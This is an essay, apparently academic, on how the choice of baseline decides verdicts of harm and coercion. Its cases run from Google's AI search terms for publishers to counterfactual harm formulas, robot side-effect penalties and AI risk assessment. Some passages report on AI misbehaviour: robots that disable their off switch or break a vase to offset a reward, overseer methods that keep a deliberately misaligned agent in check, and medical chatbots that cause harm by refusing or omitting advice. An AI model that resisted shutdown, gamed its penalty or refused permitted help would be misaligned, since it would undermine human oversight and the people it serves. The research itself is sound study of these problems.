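This is feedback, and it shouldn't decide whether the proposal is a threat. In the slave's case, years of beatings make the next one expected but not acceptable. Nozick could appeal to the morally required baseline there because nobody may beat a slave. A publisher can appeal to it only if it had a right to be listed without having its content used in AI answers. If it had that right, the morally required baseline is 65, which the publisher prefers to the expected baseline of 20, so the proposal is still a threat. If Google may list sites on any terms it likes, both baselines are now 20 and the proposal is an offer.

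Harry Frankfurt objected to baselines that rely on what someone normally does, because they imply that a shopkeeper threatens customers whenever he raises his prices. Zimmerman (1981) reports in *Coercive Wage Offers* that Frankfurt instead counts a butcher's price rise as a threat only if the butcher takes improper advantage of having the customer in his power. Google could describe its new terms as an ordinary price rise. Under Frankfurt's test, it matters how dependent publishers are on Google, and the CMA's finding about Google's market status is good evidence of that dependence that doesn't assume a right to be listed. But dependence alone isn't enough, and someone still has to explain why Google's use of it is improper.

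Alan Wertheimer's test defines coercion partly in moral terms. As Kiener describes it, the proposal must be illegitimate, and the victim must be morally entitled to give in. A publisher that would lose 50 by refusing is surely entitled to give in. Whether it is coerced therefore depends on whether removing it from search would wrong it, which depends on whether it has a right to be listed. Publishers would be arguing in a circle if they claimed that right because removal is coercive, and called removal coercive because it violates the right.

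Some theorists who include morality in the definition hold that a proposal can be illegitimate because it links two things that are acceptable separately, which gives publishers another argument. In Kiener's example of blackmail, someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes and recruiting for a trial are each legitimate. Similarly, Google might be free to drop a publisher and to ask for its pages, but wrong to make one depend on the other.

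Competition law has long restricted dominant firms that tie one product to another, and the CMA relied on a similar power. It expects its rule to improve the quality and availability of web content for consumers and to let other AI companies compete with Google on more equal terms. Both reasons support the rule without assuming that publishers have a right to be listed or that Google has wronged them. They support letting a publisher that refuses keep whatever place the ordinary ranking would have given it, which is narrower than a right to be listed. Another British rule, described in Deccan Chronicle's *UK Introduces New Rules to Ensure Fairness in Google Search* (2026), requires Google to rank results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", which also doesn't guarantee anyone a place.

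### Whether an offer can coerce

Zimmerman thought moral baselines made the concept of coercion useless in the arguments where people most want to use it. Critics of capitalism say that workers who must choose between a bad job and starvation are coerced into the job. Nozick replied in 1974 that they choose voluntarily if everyone else acted within their rights. Zimmerman observed that, on this view, we can't tell whether the wage bargain is coercive until we have decided whether capitalism is just, and by then nobody would care about the answer. He also thought that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that moral baselines miss this.

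Zimmerman proposed a test for coercive offers that does not appeal to prior rights. The recipient must strongly prefer some other feasible starting point, and the person making the offer must be actively preventing the recipient from having it. In his example, one factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a terrible job there. The owner of the island's only other factory finds the man on the beach and offers him an equally bad job. Zimmerman held that both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from better work on the mainland.

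The publisher would strongly prefer to appear in ordinary search results without having its content used in Google's AI answers. That was feasible, since Google has now built a control that allows it. It is harder to say whether Google was preventing publishers from having that option or merely declining to provide it. In Zimmerman's penicillin cases, a seller who quietly corners the market and then charges an outrageous price coerces the sick, in his view, whereas a seller who charges that price after an accident destroys all other stocks merely exploits them. In August 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google is more like the first seller if those payments kept publishers from finding readers through other search engines, and more like the second if people simply prefer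 Google.

Even this test may not avoid rights entirely. An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's article sent him two cases. In one, a thief takes a car that a man needs for work and offers to return it if he does a disagreeable task. In the other, the man had stolen the car years earlier, and its owner takes it back and makes the same offer. In both cases the man loses something he strongly wants to keep, but only the thief had no right to take it. Zimmerman admitted that he wasn't sure about the second case. Someone who thinks the owner's offer is harmless will probably want to know whether a place in Google's index belongs to Google or to the publisher.

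The size of the penalty matters too. Zimmerman held that a threat coerces only if complying is much better for the victim than refusing:

(value of complying) − (value of refusing) ≥ n

He didn't think anyone could set the threshold n precisely. The British rule reduces the publisher's gap from 70 − 20 = 50 under Google's old terms to 70 − 65 = 5. This removes most of the pressure, although the publisher still earns 30 less than before AI answers existed. Publishers warned the CMA that some would still feel unable to opt out because AI answers are so prominent on the page.

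Consent to a proposal may be invalid even if the proposal counts as an offer. Zimmerman imagined a passer-by who will rescue a drowning man only in return for his life savings. He denied that the passer-by coerces the man, but thought the promise was probably void anyway because the terms are so exploitative. If that is right, a publisher could concede that it has no right to be listed and still argue that its agreement shouldn't bind it. It would then need a standard for fair terms, such as the price Google would have to pay if several search engines of similar size competed for the publisher's pages. The CMA would also need such a standard if it took steps to ensure a "fair exchange of value", which it has said it may do later.

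### What silence means

The British rule lets Google use a publisher's pages until the publisher objects. Several publishers and campaign groups had asked instead for an opt-in rule, under which Google would need explicit consent. Both rules let publishers choose, but an opt-in rule gives them the initial right over their pages, so their silence counts as refusal rather than consent.

Suppose that of 1,000 publishers, 100 would take the trouble to agree, 150 would take the trouble to refuse, and 750 would do nothing.

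| Rule | Publishers whose pages feed AI | Publishers whose pages don't |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 100 | 900 |
| Opt-out | 850 | 150 |

Google could cite the 850 as evidence that publishers are content with an opt-out rule, while under an opt-in rule publishers could cite the 900 as evidence that few of them want to take part. Both figures include the same 750 silent publishers, so they can't justify either rule. Silence is especially weak evidence now because publishers have been waiting for data on clicks and can't refuse one AI feature without refusing them all. The Commission should keep this in mind when it reads the answers to its questionnaire.

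A better argument for opt-in is based on what publishers originally agreed to. Some told the CMA that they had let Google crawl their pages only so that it could display and link to them in search results. Letting a neighbour cross your garden to reach the bus stop doesn't give him permission to pick your apples. Because this argument is about what the permission covers, it doesn't require any claim about harm.

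A publisher that didn't block Google's crawler in 2010 knew what it was getting in return, so its silence is some evidence that it accepted the terms of search at the time, though not terms that nobody had yet proposed. This weakens a reply Google might make, that publishers never gave permission for search either, since search has always run on an opt-out rule and most of them just didn't block the crawler. The CMA didn't rule on this argument. It said its requirement was separate from copyright policy, which the government was still working on, so British copyright law may yet give the starting right to publishers.

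Google told the CMA that if publishers could refuse AI training but still appear in AI answers outside search, they would be "free-riding", because they would gain readers from products that couldn't exist without training. That complaint is fair only if publishers owe Google training data in return for readers. Publishers could reply that Google free-rides on their reporting, which assumes that Google owes them something for it. The CMA declined to require separate controls because it had seen no evidence that its aims required them, so it didn't have to decide what either side owed the other.

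### Asking permission and paying afterwards

*Consent and Compensation* (2024), by the law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun, proposes a way to protect copyright owners who stay silent as well as those who object. Owners who had documented infringement could use a simple procedure to have their works removed from AI firms' databases. Firms would also pay a levy to compensate owners whose work they had used without a licence, including those who never objected. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the removal procedure would give owners who object something close to a property rule, while the levy would protect the rest through a liability rule.

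The usual objection to requiring consent is the cost of obtaining it. Suppose a developer wants to use work by a million authors. Each author's work is worth $5 to the developer, and each author would accept $1, but finding and asking an author costs $20. If the developer must ask, it asks nobody, and they miss a deal both sides would have accepted. If it may use the work unless someone objects, it gains $5 million and the authors get nothing. If it pays a levy of $1 per author, plus 50 cents per author to distribute the money, it keeps $3.5 million and each author gets $1.

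The cost of asking is a good reason not to require a separate negotiation with every author, but it doesn't justify paying nothing, because a developer that can't afford to ask can still afford the levy. An opt-out rule shifts the work to authors. Each might have to find fifty developers and write to all of them, which is why Pasquale and Sun want a streamlined procedure.

Pasquale and Sun's proposal still needs a reason why authors should receive anything. If the reason is that firms took something the authors owned, the proposal depends on whether training is fair use. The removal procedure has the same weakness because it applies only after an author has documented infringement. Pasquale and Sun also argue that generative AI depends on human work but is undermining the supply of it by competing with the people who produce it and not paying them. A levy that keeps those people working could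 be worth its cost even if no author had a right to a fee. But this argument would favour spending the money where it would produce the most new work, which might mean paying young writers more than the owners of large back catalogues.

### Reasonable expectations of privacy

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent to the use of personal data isn't freely given if a person can't refuse "without detriment". Whether refusing is a detriment depends on the baseline. In November 2023 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that they could accept tracking for personalised advertising or pay for a subscription, which started at €9.99 a month. Refusing cost users €9.99 a month if the baseline was a free service without tracking, but both options could be seen as offers if it was having no account. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets the baseline for the largest platforms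 by requiring them to provide an equivalent but less personalised service to people who refuse. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million under that law in April 2025.

Elsewhere the law relies on what people expect. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and since Katz v United States (1967) judges have asked whether the police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Critics call this test circular because people's expectations presumably depend on what judges allow. If judges let the police read everyone's email, people would stop expecting their email to be private, and reading it would no longer intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered what would happen if the government announced on television that it would enter homes without warrants. It said judges would then have to ask what people should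 be able to expect, which replaces the expected baseline with a moralised one.

In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether people's expectations of privacy follow the law. They used Riley v California, a 2014 case in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was unanimous, surprising and widely reported, so it should have changed expectations if any ruling could. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed census-weighted samples of Americans shortly before the ruling, immediately after it, and one and two years later.

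Expectations of privacy in phones rose immediately after the ruling, but only slightly, and only among the 40% of people who said they had heard of it. The increase had disappeared a year later, and after two years expectations were still at their level before the ruling. Kugler and Strahilevitz concluded that rulings influence expectations only weakly and briefly, and that in the long term the circularity is a myth.

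The study tested whether court rulings change public expectations. Its results suggest that judges who consult surveys of those expectations won't just be measuring the effect of their own last decision. That makes expectations more useful as an independent fact than critics had assumed. But even if rulings don't change expectations, a judge can still argue in a circle by calling an expectation unreasonable because the law allows the search, and then allowing the search because the expectation is unreasonable. Even a stable expectation doesn't show what the law should protect, since people might confidently expect the police to read their messages and still be right to object.

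The study also examined only one ruling, which increased privacy. People's expectations may respond more to what they see over many years than to court decisions that most of them never hear about. Companies' conduct is more likely than court rulings to influence expectations about AI training.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, issued guidance on AI models in *Opinion 28/2024*. A company may sometimes train a model on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and people's own interests and rights don't outweigh it. People's reasonable expectations are one consideration in that weighing, whereas in the American test they can decide whether the Fourth Amendment applies at all. The Board lists facts relevant to those expectations, including whether the data was public, how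 the person and the company are connected, where the company got the data, and whether people know that it is online.

Suppose a woman described an illness on a public forum in 2012, and a company now wants to train a model on her post. She could have expected strangers to read it, but hardly that a language model would learn from it. If the company could change what she could reasonably expect by adding a sentence to its privacy policy, it could lower her protection whenever it liked. The Board says, however, that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean that people can reasonably expect it. It also suggests that companies let people opt out before training begins, without giving a reason. This would strengthen the company's case, but the company would still have the right to use her post unless she opted out.

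The Board's guidance protects less well against a slower kind of feedback. As more companies collect public posts and newspapers report on it, more people will expect it, including people who never read a privacy policy. Someone who posts about an illness in 2026 probably knows more about AI training than the woman did in 2012, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that the later poster took a known risk. But if companies created that expectation by collecting posts without asking, the expectation can't be the reason they were allowed to start.

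## Formal measures of harm for AI systems

A programmer can't leave part of the baseline to judgement, as a regulator can when weighing what a forum user could reasonably expect, because an AI system can't calculate harm until someone has specified the baseline exactly. Researchers have tried to specify baselines for medical treatment, driving and household robots, choosing a different kind each time.

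### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual comparative account into a formula. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, who live or die as if untreated. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so a program that compares only survival rates would not favor either. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

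A program needs a causal model to detect this difference. Such a model lists variables, such as treatment and survival, and gives a rule for working out each one from its causes, including unobserved background factors. This example has three independent background factors: 50% of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. To work out what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, the program uses what did happen to narrow down the background factors, then applies the rules again with the new treatment.

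For outcomes that one can list, the harm of an action is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome, and U how well off the person is. ā is the default action, meaning the action or policy the program uses for comparison, and y* is an outcome the default might have had. P is the probability, given everything that happened, that the default would have led to y*. The sum runs over every possible y*. This is the formula from the first section, averaged over what might have happened in the baseline.

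Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but that reveals nothing about whether he was robust, so there is a 50% chance that he would have lived untreated. The harm to him is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must have been resistant and not robust, so he would have died anyway and the harm is zero. For 1,000 patients, of whom 500 would survive untreated, the results are:

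| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 800 | 300 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 800 | 400 | 100 |

Benefit minus harm is 300 in both rows. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in average welfare over the default, so a program that maximises average welfare will cause one more death whenever that saves one more life. To avoid this, they subtract λh from welfare, where λ sets how averse the program is to causing harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 800 and treatment 2 scores 700.

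They tried this on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model for symptoms that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. The dose that improved symptoms most on average was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose fell to 17.3. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average improvement. "Harm" here means worse symptoms than the patient would have had without the drug. Side effects such as weight gain count only if they affect the symptom score.

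Richens and colleagues prove that a simpler method, training a program on a score that penalises bad outcomes or risky treatments, can't produce the same caution in all conditions. Their proof covers any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. If outcomes matter enough to the person's welfare, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make a program that maximises the score cause needless harm, meaning that another action would have done less harm without lowering average welfare. Retraining the program in the new conditions doesn't prevent this. For instance, a program that avoids variable results picks lower, safer doses of aripiprazole. But if untreated patients' results began to vary widely and higher doses reduced that variation, the program would choose a dose that was both less effective and more harmful than the one that maximised average welfare.

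The theorem proves that such a change exists but does not show that it is likely. The matching guarantee is that a program which subtracts λh never causes needless harm in this sense. It holds for any default action, including a terrible one.

### Choosing the default action

Richens and colleagues treat the default as an input, like the control group in a trial, and offer no general method for choosing it. The verdict on the two treatments depends on it completely. Using their model, one can count the patients in every 1,000 who would die under each option but would have lived under the default:

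| Default action | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Treatment 1 | 300 | 0 | 160 |
| Treatment 2 | 400 | 160 | 0 |

If a hospital already uses treatment 2 and takes its existing practice as the default, the program will count treatment 1 as the harmful option.

The same thing happens in another of their examples, in which Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalizes variability never chooses the trade. One that is sufficiently averse to harm does, because the default is to leave the investment alone and the trade always returns $10 more than that. But if the default were to hold the $80 in cash, the same trade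 would leave Alice worse off than the default about 38% of the time.

Richens and colleagues choose the default action case by case, often based on the agent's duties. When a doctor who should have given treatment 1 does nothing and the patient dies, they compare this with treatment 1, which would have saved such a patient 60% of the time, so the harm is 0.6. When a bystander with no duty of care does the same, the default is doing nothing, so the harm is zero. Similarly, they hold that keeping golf clubs from a friend is harmless, but that a shop clerk who keeps them from a customer who has paid does harm. These baselines are moralised but not circular, because the doctor's duty comes from her job and the customer's claim from his payment.

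### What a trial can't reveal

The figure of 100 patients killed by treatment 2 depends on the assumption that allergy to the drug is independent of robustness, the ability to survive untreated. If all 200 allergic patients would have died untreated, the treatment killed nobody who would otherwise have lived. If all 200 were robust, it killed 200 who would have lived. In every case, the survival rates would be 50% without treatment and 80% with it. A trial can't show which case is true because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

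*Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critical paper that shares its main title with the work of Richens and colleagues, makes this objection. It contrasts their kind of measure with an "interventionist" one, which doesn't require knowing how a single patient would have fared under both options. Trials can still give lower and upper limits for counterfactual harm, here 0 and 200, but these may be too far apart to guide a doctor.

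In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) worked out exactly which measures one can estimate from data when treatment is as good as random among similar people. To be estimable, a measure must be a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome under a single option. Consider a judge who can release an arrestee, release him under supervision, or detain him. An estimable measure can include a penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released, since that depends on one unobserved outcome. It can't include an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, since that depends on how the same person would behave under two options.

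Koch and Imai also show that when there are only two options, any measure of this kind ranks them the same way as some ordinary score based on actual outcomes. So in a choice between treatment 2 and no treatment, a measure of harm can change the decision only by using assumptions from outside the trial, such as a theory of how the allergy works.

In an older criticism, *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud point out that if the outcome is death, a policy that minimises counterfactual harm will generally let more people die than one based on survival. Suppose treatment 2 is the only drug available. Giving it scores 800 − 100λ and withholding it scores 500, so a program with λ above 3 withholds it, and 300 more patients in every 1,000 die. Someone who thinks killing is much worse than failing to save may accept those extra deaths, but they would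 have to defend that view, because the formula takes λ as given.

Another doubt is whether the counterfactual outcomes are real. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, accepts that some probabilistic causal models can't be completed with hidden factors that correspond to anything in the world, and develops a different way to assess counterfactuals in those cases. Pitcovski and Peet's quantum examples raised the same doubt. A programmer who writes a deterministic rule assumes that the counterfactual outcomes are real.

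### The car that steers into a fence

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaced the default action with a default utility, a level of welfare below which a person counts as having fared badly. In its main example, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The manufacturer's standard allows drivers 10 seconds to take control after an alert, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, he would have hit the stationary car and suffered worse injuries. Let his welfare be 1 if unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car.

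Under their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's welfare is below the default utility.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if a further condition holds:

3. The alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

The second condition uses a technical notion of cause that lets us change the action while holding some facts as they actually were. Bob's car never hit the stationary car. If we hold that fixed and imagine that his car hadn't steered, he would have been unhurt, so steering caused his injury. This is how the definition handles pre-emption. The third condition depends on what would really have happened without steering. Bob would have hit the stationary car.

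Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. Whether the car harmed him depends on whether the model includes that option, and on the default:

| Default utility | Car could only steer or do nothing | Car could also have alerted Bob, who would have escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unhurt) | Harm, but not strict harm | Strict harm |
| 0.5 (hurt by the fence) | No harm | No harm |

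Beckers and colleagues aim to show precisely where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, not to settle the dispute. Part of the disagreement can be tested. Engineers could put drivers in a simulator, alert them 8 seconds before a crash and count how many escape. If everyone who fails to escape hits the car, an alert beats the fence on average only if more than half escape unhurt. If only 20% do, the fence is the better policy, with an average welfare of 0.5 against 0.2 for the alert, and the manufacturer can defend it without deciding what Bob was owed. But Bob might have been one of the 20%, and the test doesn't show whether the default for him should be 1 or 0.5.

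Beckers and colleagues often base defaults on social norms. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but not in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Similarly, Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, unless Robin is his long-serving caddie and has received a set at the start of every season. Like Richens and colleagues, they give no general method for choosing defaults, and they consider it a strength that people who disagree about harm can express their disagreement by choosing different defaults.

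The two teams have criticised each other's baselines. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the measured harm is zero, even though the drug hurt the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the result is zero only because the action is being compared with itself, and that anyone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug. This reply answers the objection only for users who already know which comparison to make.

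Their own counterexample is more damaging. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf club, unaware that Eve plans to rob him. Eve robs him, but would not have dared if he had been holding the club. Suppose Bob's welfare is 0 if Eve robs him, 0.5 if nothing happens and 1 if he has the club. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default must be above 0. But then Alice harmed him too, because he ended up below the default and would have been better off with the club. Bob had a claim against Eve not to be robbed, but no claim against Alice to her club. A single default level of welfare can't reflect whom a claim is against, but one can choose a separate default action for each person.

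### A robot in the house

Someone who programs a household robot usually can't list everything it might damage, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) looked for a general penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. At each step the robot earns its task reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the current state is from a baseline state and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty should be large enough that the robot goes around a vase in its path, but small enough that it still breaks eggs when asked for an omelette.

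Relative reachability measures d by the options the robot has closed off:

d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s))

R measures how easily the robot can get from one state to another. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. Three vases, each whole or broken, can be in eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of the eight out of reach, so the penalty d is 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, so d is 0.875. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, is 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

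Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Q_i is how well the robot could do at goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals can be random. In one test, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, since breaking an object makes many different goals harder to achieve. Gains in ability count as well as losses, because a robot that disabled its off switch would become better able to pursue almost any goal.

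Both methods need a baseline. Three obvious choices are the state of the house when the robot started, the state it would be in if the robot had never acted, and the state it would be in if the robot did nothing at this step. Suppose a vase is about to fall. The robot gets 5 points for catching it, and ten minutes remain. With either of the first two baselines, the robot loses 1 point for every minute the vase's condition differs from the baseline. With the third, it loses 1 point each time an action makes a difference compared with doing nothing at that moment.

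| Baseline | Let it fall | Catch it and keep it safe | Catch it, then smash it a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state (vase whole) | −10 | 5 | −4 |
| Never acting (vase broken) | 0 | −5 | 4 |
| Doing nothing at this step | 0 | 4 | 3 |

With the middle baseline, the robot does best by collecting its reward and then destroying the vase. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and they produced it in a small simulation where the robot had to take a vase off a conveyor belt. Under several versions of the penalty, the robot took the vase off and then put it back on to break. A version that ignored all reversible changes avoided the problem, because moving the vase is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

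Using the starting state as the baseline works well in the vase example but badly when other people are changing things. In another simulated world, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. Penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility therefore both led the robot to take the sushi off the belt before it reached him. A robot with no penalty mostly left it alone.

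Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. All three baselines passed two of them, in which the robot had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner and bumping into a person. They differed on the other three:

| Baseline | Blocks changes already under way? | Undoes its own good work? | Disables its off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never acting | No | Yes | No |
| Doing nothing at this step | No | No | No |

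The off-switch result depends on how the test is set up. In Krakovna and colleagues' version, agents whose penalties used the starting-state baseline left the switch alone.

The baseline that works best is what would happen if the system did nothing at the current step, but it needs a correction for delayed effects. A robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt has broken nothing yet, and by the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Both methods therefore compare what would follow if the robot took the action and then did nothing with what would follow if it did nothing from the current step on.

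Krakovna and colleagues point out that looking ahead doesn't fix every problem with using inaction as the baseline. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as harm by comparison. They suggest following the road as a better default, but admit that it is hard to define such a default for every task.

Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline assumes a different reason why the world is in good order: people arranged it that way before the robot arrived, processes already running keep it that way, or people keep responding to what the robot does. One can check these assumptions without first deciding what counts as harm, but the test worlds themselves depend on the researchers' verdicts, such as the undisputed one that the customer may eat the sushi. If a toddler were about to swallow a battery, the robot should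 interfere, yet a robot that does nothing incurs no penalty however badly things turn out.

### Language models and recent work

The 2018 and 2019 experiments used tiny grid worlds and mostly gave the robot a perfect model of its surroundings. Later work has kept the same baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) again compares each action with doing nothing at that step, for the same reasons. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Several overseers, which may be smaller models, score each action an agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a human. The system increases the penalty's weight after a bad outcome and reduces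 it after a good one, so that the rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a level the user has chosen.

Weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent in check on software tasks, and the method greatly reduced ethical violations in text-based games. But the method guarantees safety only if the baseline action is safe, and on the winding road it isn't. Overman and Bayati suggest choosing the action that scores best on a known measure of harm. That is a sensible way to choose a fallback, but it requires someone to have already decided how to measure harm.

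A penalty can also discourage help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do one another favours that may damage the work of an absent team. In scenarios designed as traps, penalising harmful favours cut the share that harmed the absent team from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling the agents which of their edits had caused errors seemed to help them find safer ways to do the favour instead of refusing.

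A medical chatbot's refusal looks harmless if the baseline is saying nothing. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark built from doctors' real requests for specialist advice, assigns a harm score to doing nothing. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), tests of 20 language models and 4 clinical tools on the benchmark found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases.

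*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from what a model says separately from harm from what it leaves out. All six models tested caused some harm by omission. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harmful statements and 1.13 for harmful omissions, and Claude Opus averaged 0.16 and 0.79, though Opus also did the scoring. Calling an omission harmful requires a baseline for what the patient should have been told. Medical standards can supply that baseline independently of how anyone scores a chatbot.

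*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures disasters against two reference points. The first is how well things would go if nobody deployed the agent. The second, usually much worse, is how well they would go if the state of the world had nothing to do with what people want, as if all the benefits of past human effort had disappeared. If these are worth 100 and 0, an agent that breaks a vase might leave the world at 99.99, which is worse than not deploying it but hardly a catastrophe, while one that leaves the world at 10 has undone 90% of what people had. The second reference point shows how large a loss is without assuming that anyone was entitled to anything.

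### Whether a norm can set the default

A default based on a norm isn't circular if something other than the alleged harm supports the norm. For example, one reason for tipping in American restaurants doesn't assume that leaving no tip harms the waiter. Restaurants can pay waiters less because customers tip, so a diner who leaves nothing gets part of the service free.

Custom alone is a poor baseline for measuring harm, because an AI system can change it. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but sometimes misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with such tumours, doctors would miss 80 tumours and the system would miss 50, including 10 that doctors would also miss. While reading by doctors is the standard practice, the system harms 40 patients and benefits 70. Once every hospital has adopted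 the system, it becomes the standard practice, and its measured harm falls to zero even though it still misses 40 tumours that doctors would have caught. This feedback would hide a good reason to have a doctor check the scans as well.

People can choose a default because it gives the verdict they want. Richens and colleagues consider two stories with identical causal models. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to stop Eve from torturing him to death. They want the theft to count as harm and the shooting not to. So they leave out Alice's effect on Eve when calculating the harm of the theft, which gives 1, and include it for the shooting, which gives 0. Fitting a definition to clear cases is a reasonable way to find out what people mean by harm. But the 1 is then not evidence that the theft harmed Bob, because they chose the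 calculation to match that belief.

Likewise, if a manufacturer sets Bob's default at 0.5 and reports that its car did him no harm, the report adds nothing to the choice of 0.5. A written default is still easier to challenge than an unstated one, because Bob's lawyer can ask why the manufacturer chose that figure and whether it would choose the same one for its own executives.

The people affected could also agree on the default in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the risks of AI agents' actions much as an insurer would. It measures side effects against either doing nothing or a default named in a contract. A contract gives the parties who sign it an independent basis for a baseline. It could settle which baseline applies between Bob and the manufacturer, but not for the people in the stationary car,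 who did not sign it.

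## Risk judged against AI models already released

The people in the stationary car never agreed to a baseline, and most of the public never agrees to one when a company releases a powerful AI model. The company decides for itself what to compare the model with. Many developers now consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

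There is a good case for judging a model's risk against what is already available. If a chatbot tells someone which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, it repeats a warning that manufacturers print on the bottles. The answer makes nobody less safe, and withholding the chatbot because of that answer would deprive users of a useful tool without protecting anyone.

The best-known version of this idea is in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which asks how much risk open models add compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other reference point. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot. It is open if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run or alter it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in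 Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, traces the approach to an earlier policy brief.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. Researchers should name the threat and who might carry it out, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily new defences could cope, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. They said those six studies weren't enough on their own to show that open models had added risk, though they didn't call them wrong.

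They also worked through two examples. Hackers had long used automated tools to find flaws in software, and defenders could use AI too, so they judged that open models added little risk there. They reached a different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop could already produce such images, but open models let people with no skill make them of a particular person, and users could easily get around any safeguards. A useful baseline therefore has to specify who could already do what, and how easily, rather than just whether it was possible.

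A finding of low marginal risk can go out of date quickly. The one on hacking tools dates from February 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a closed model that, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

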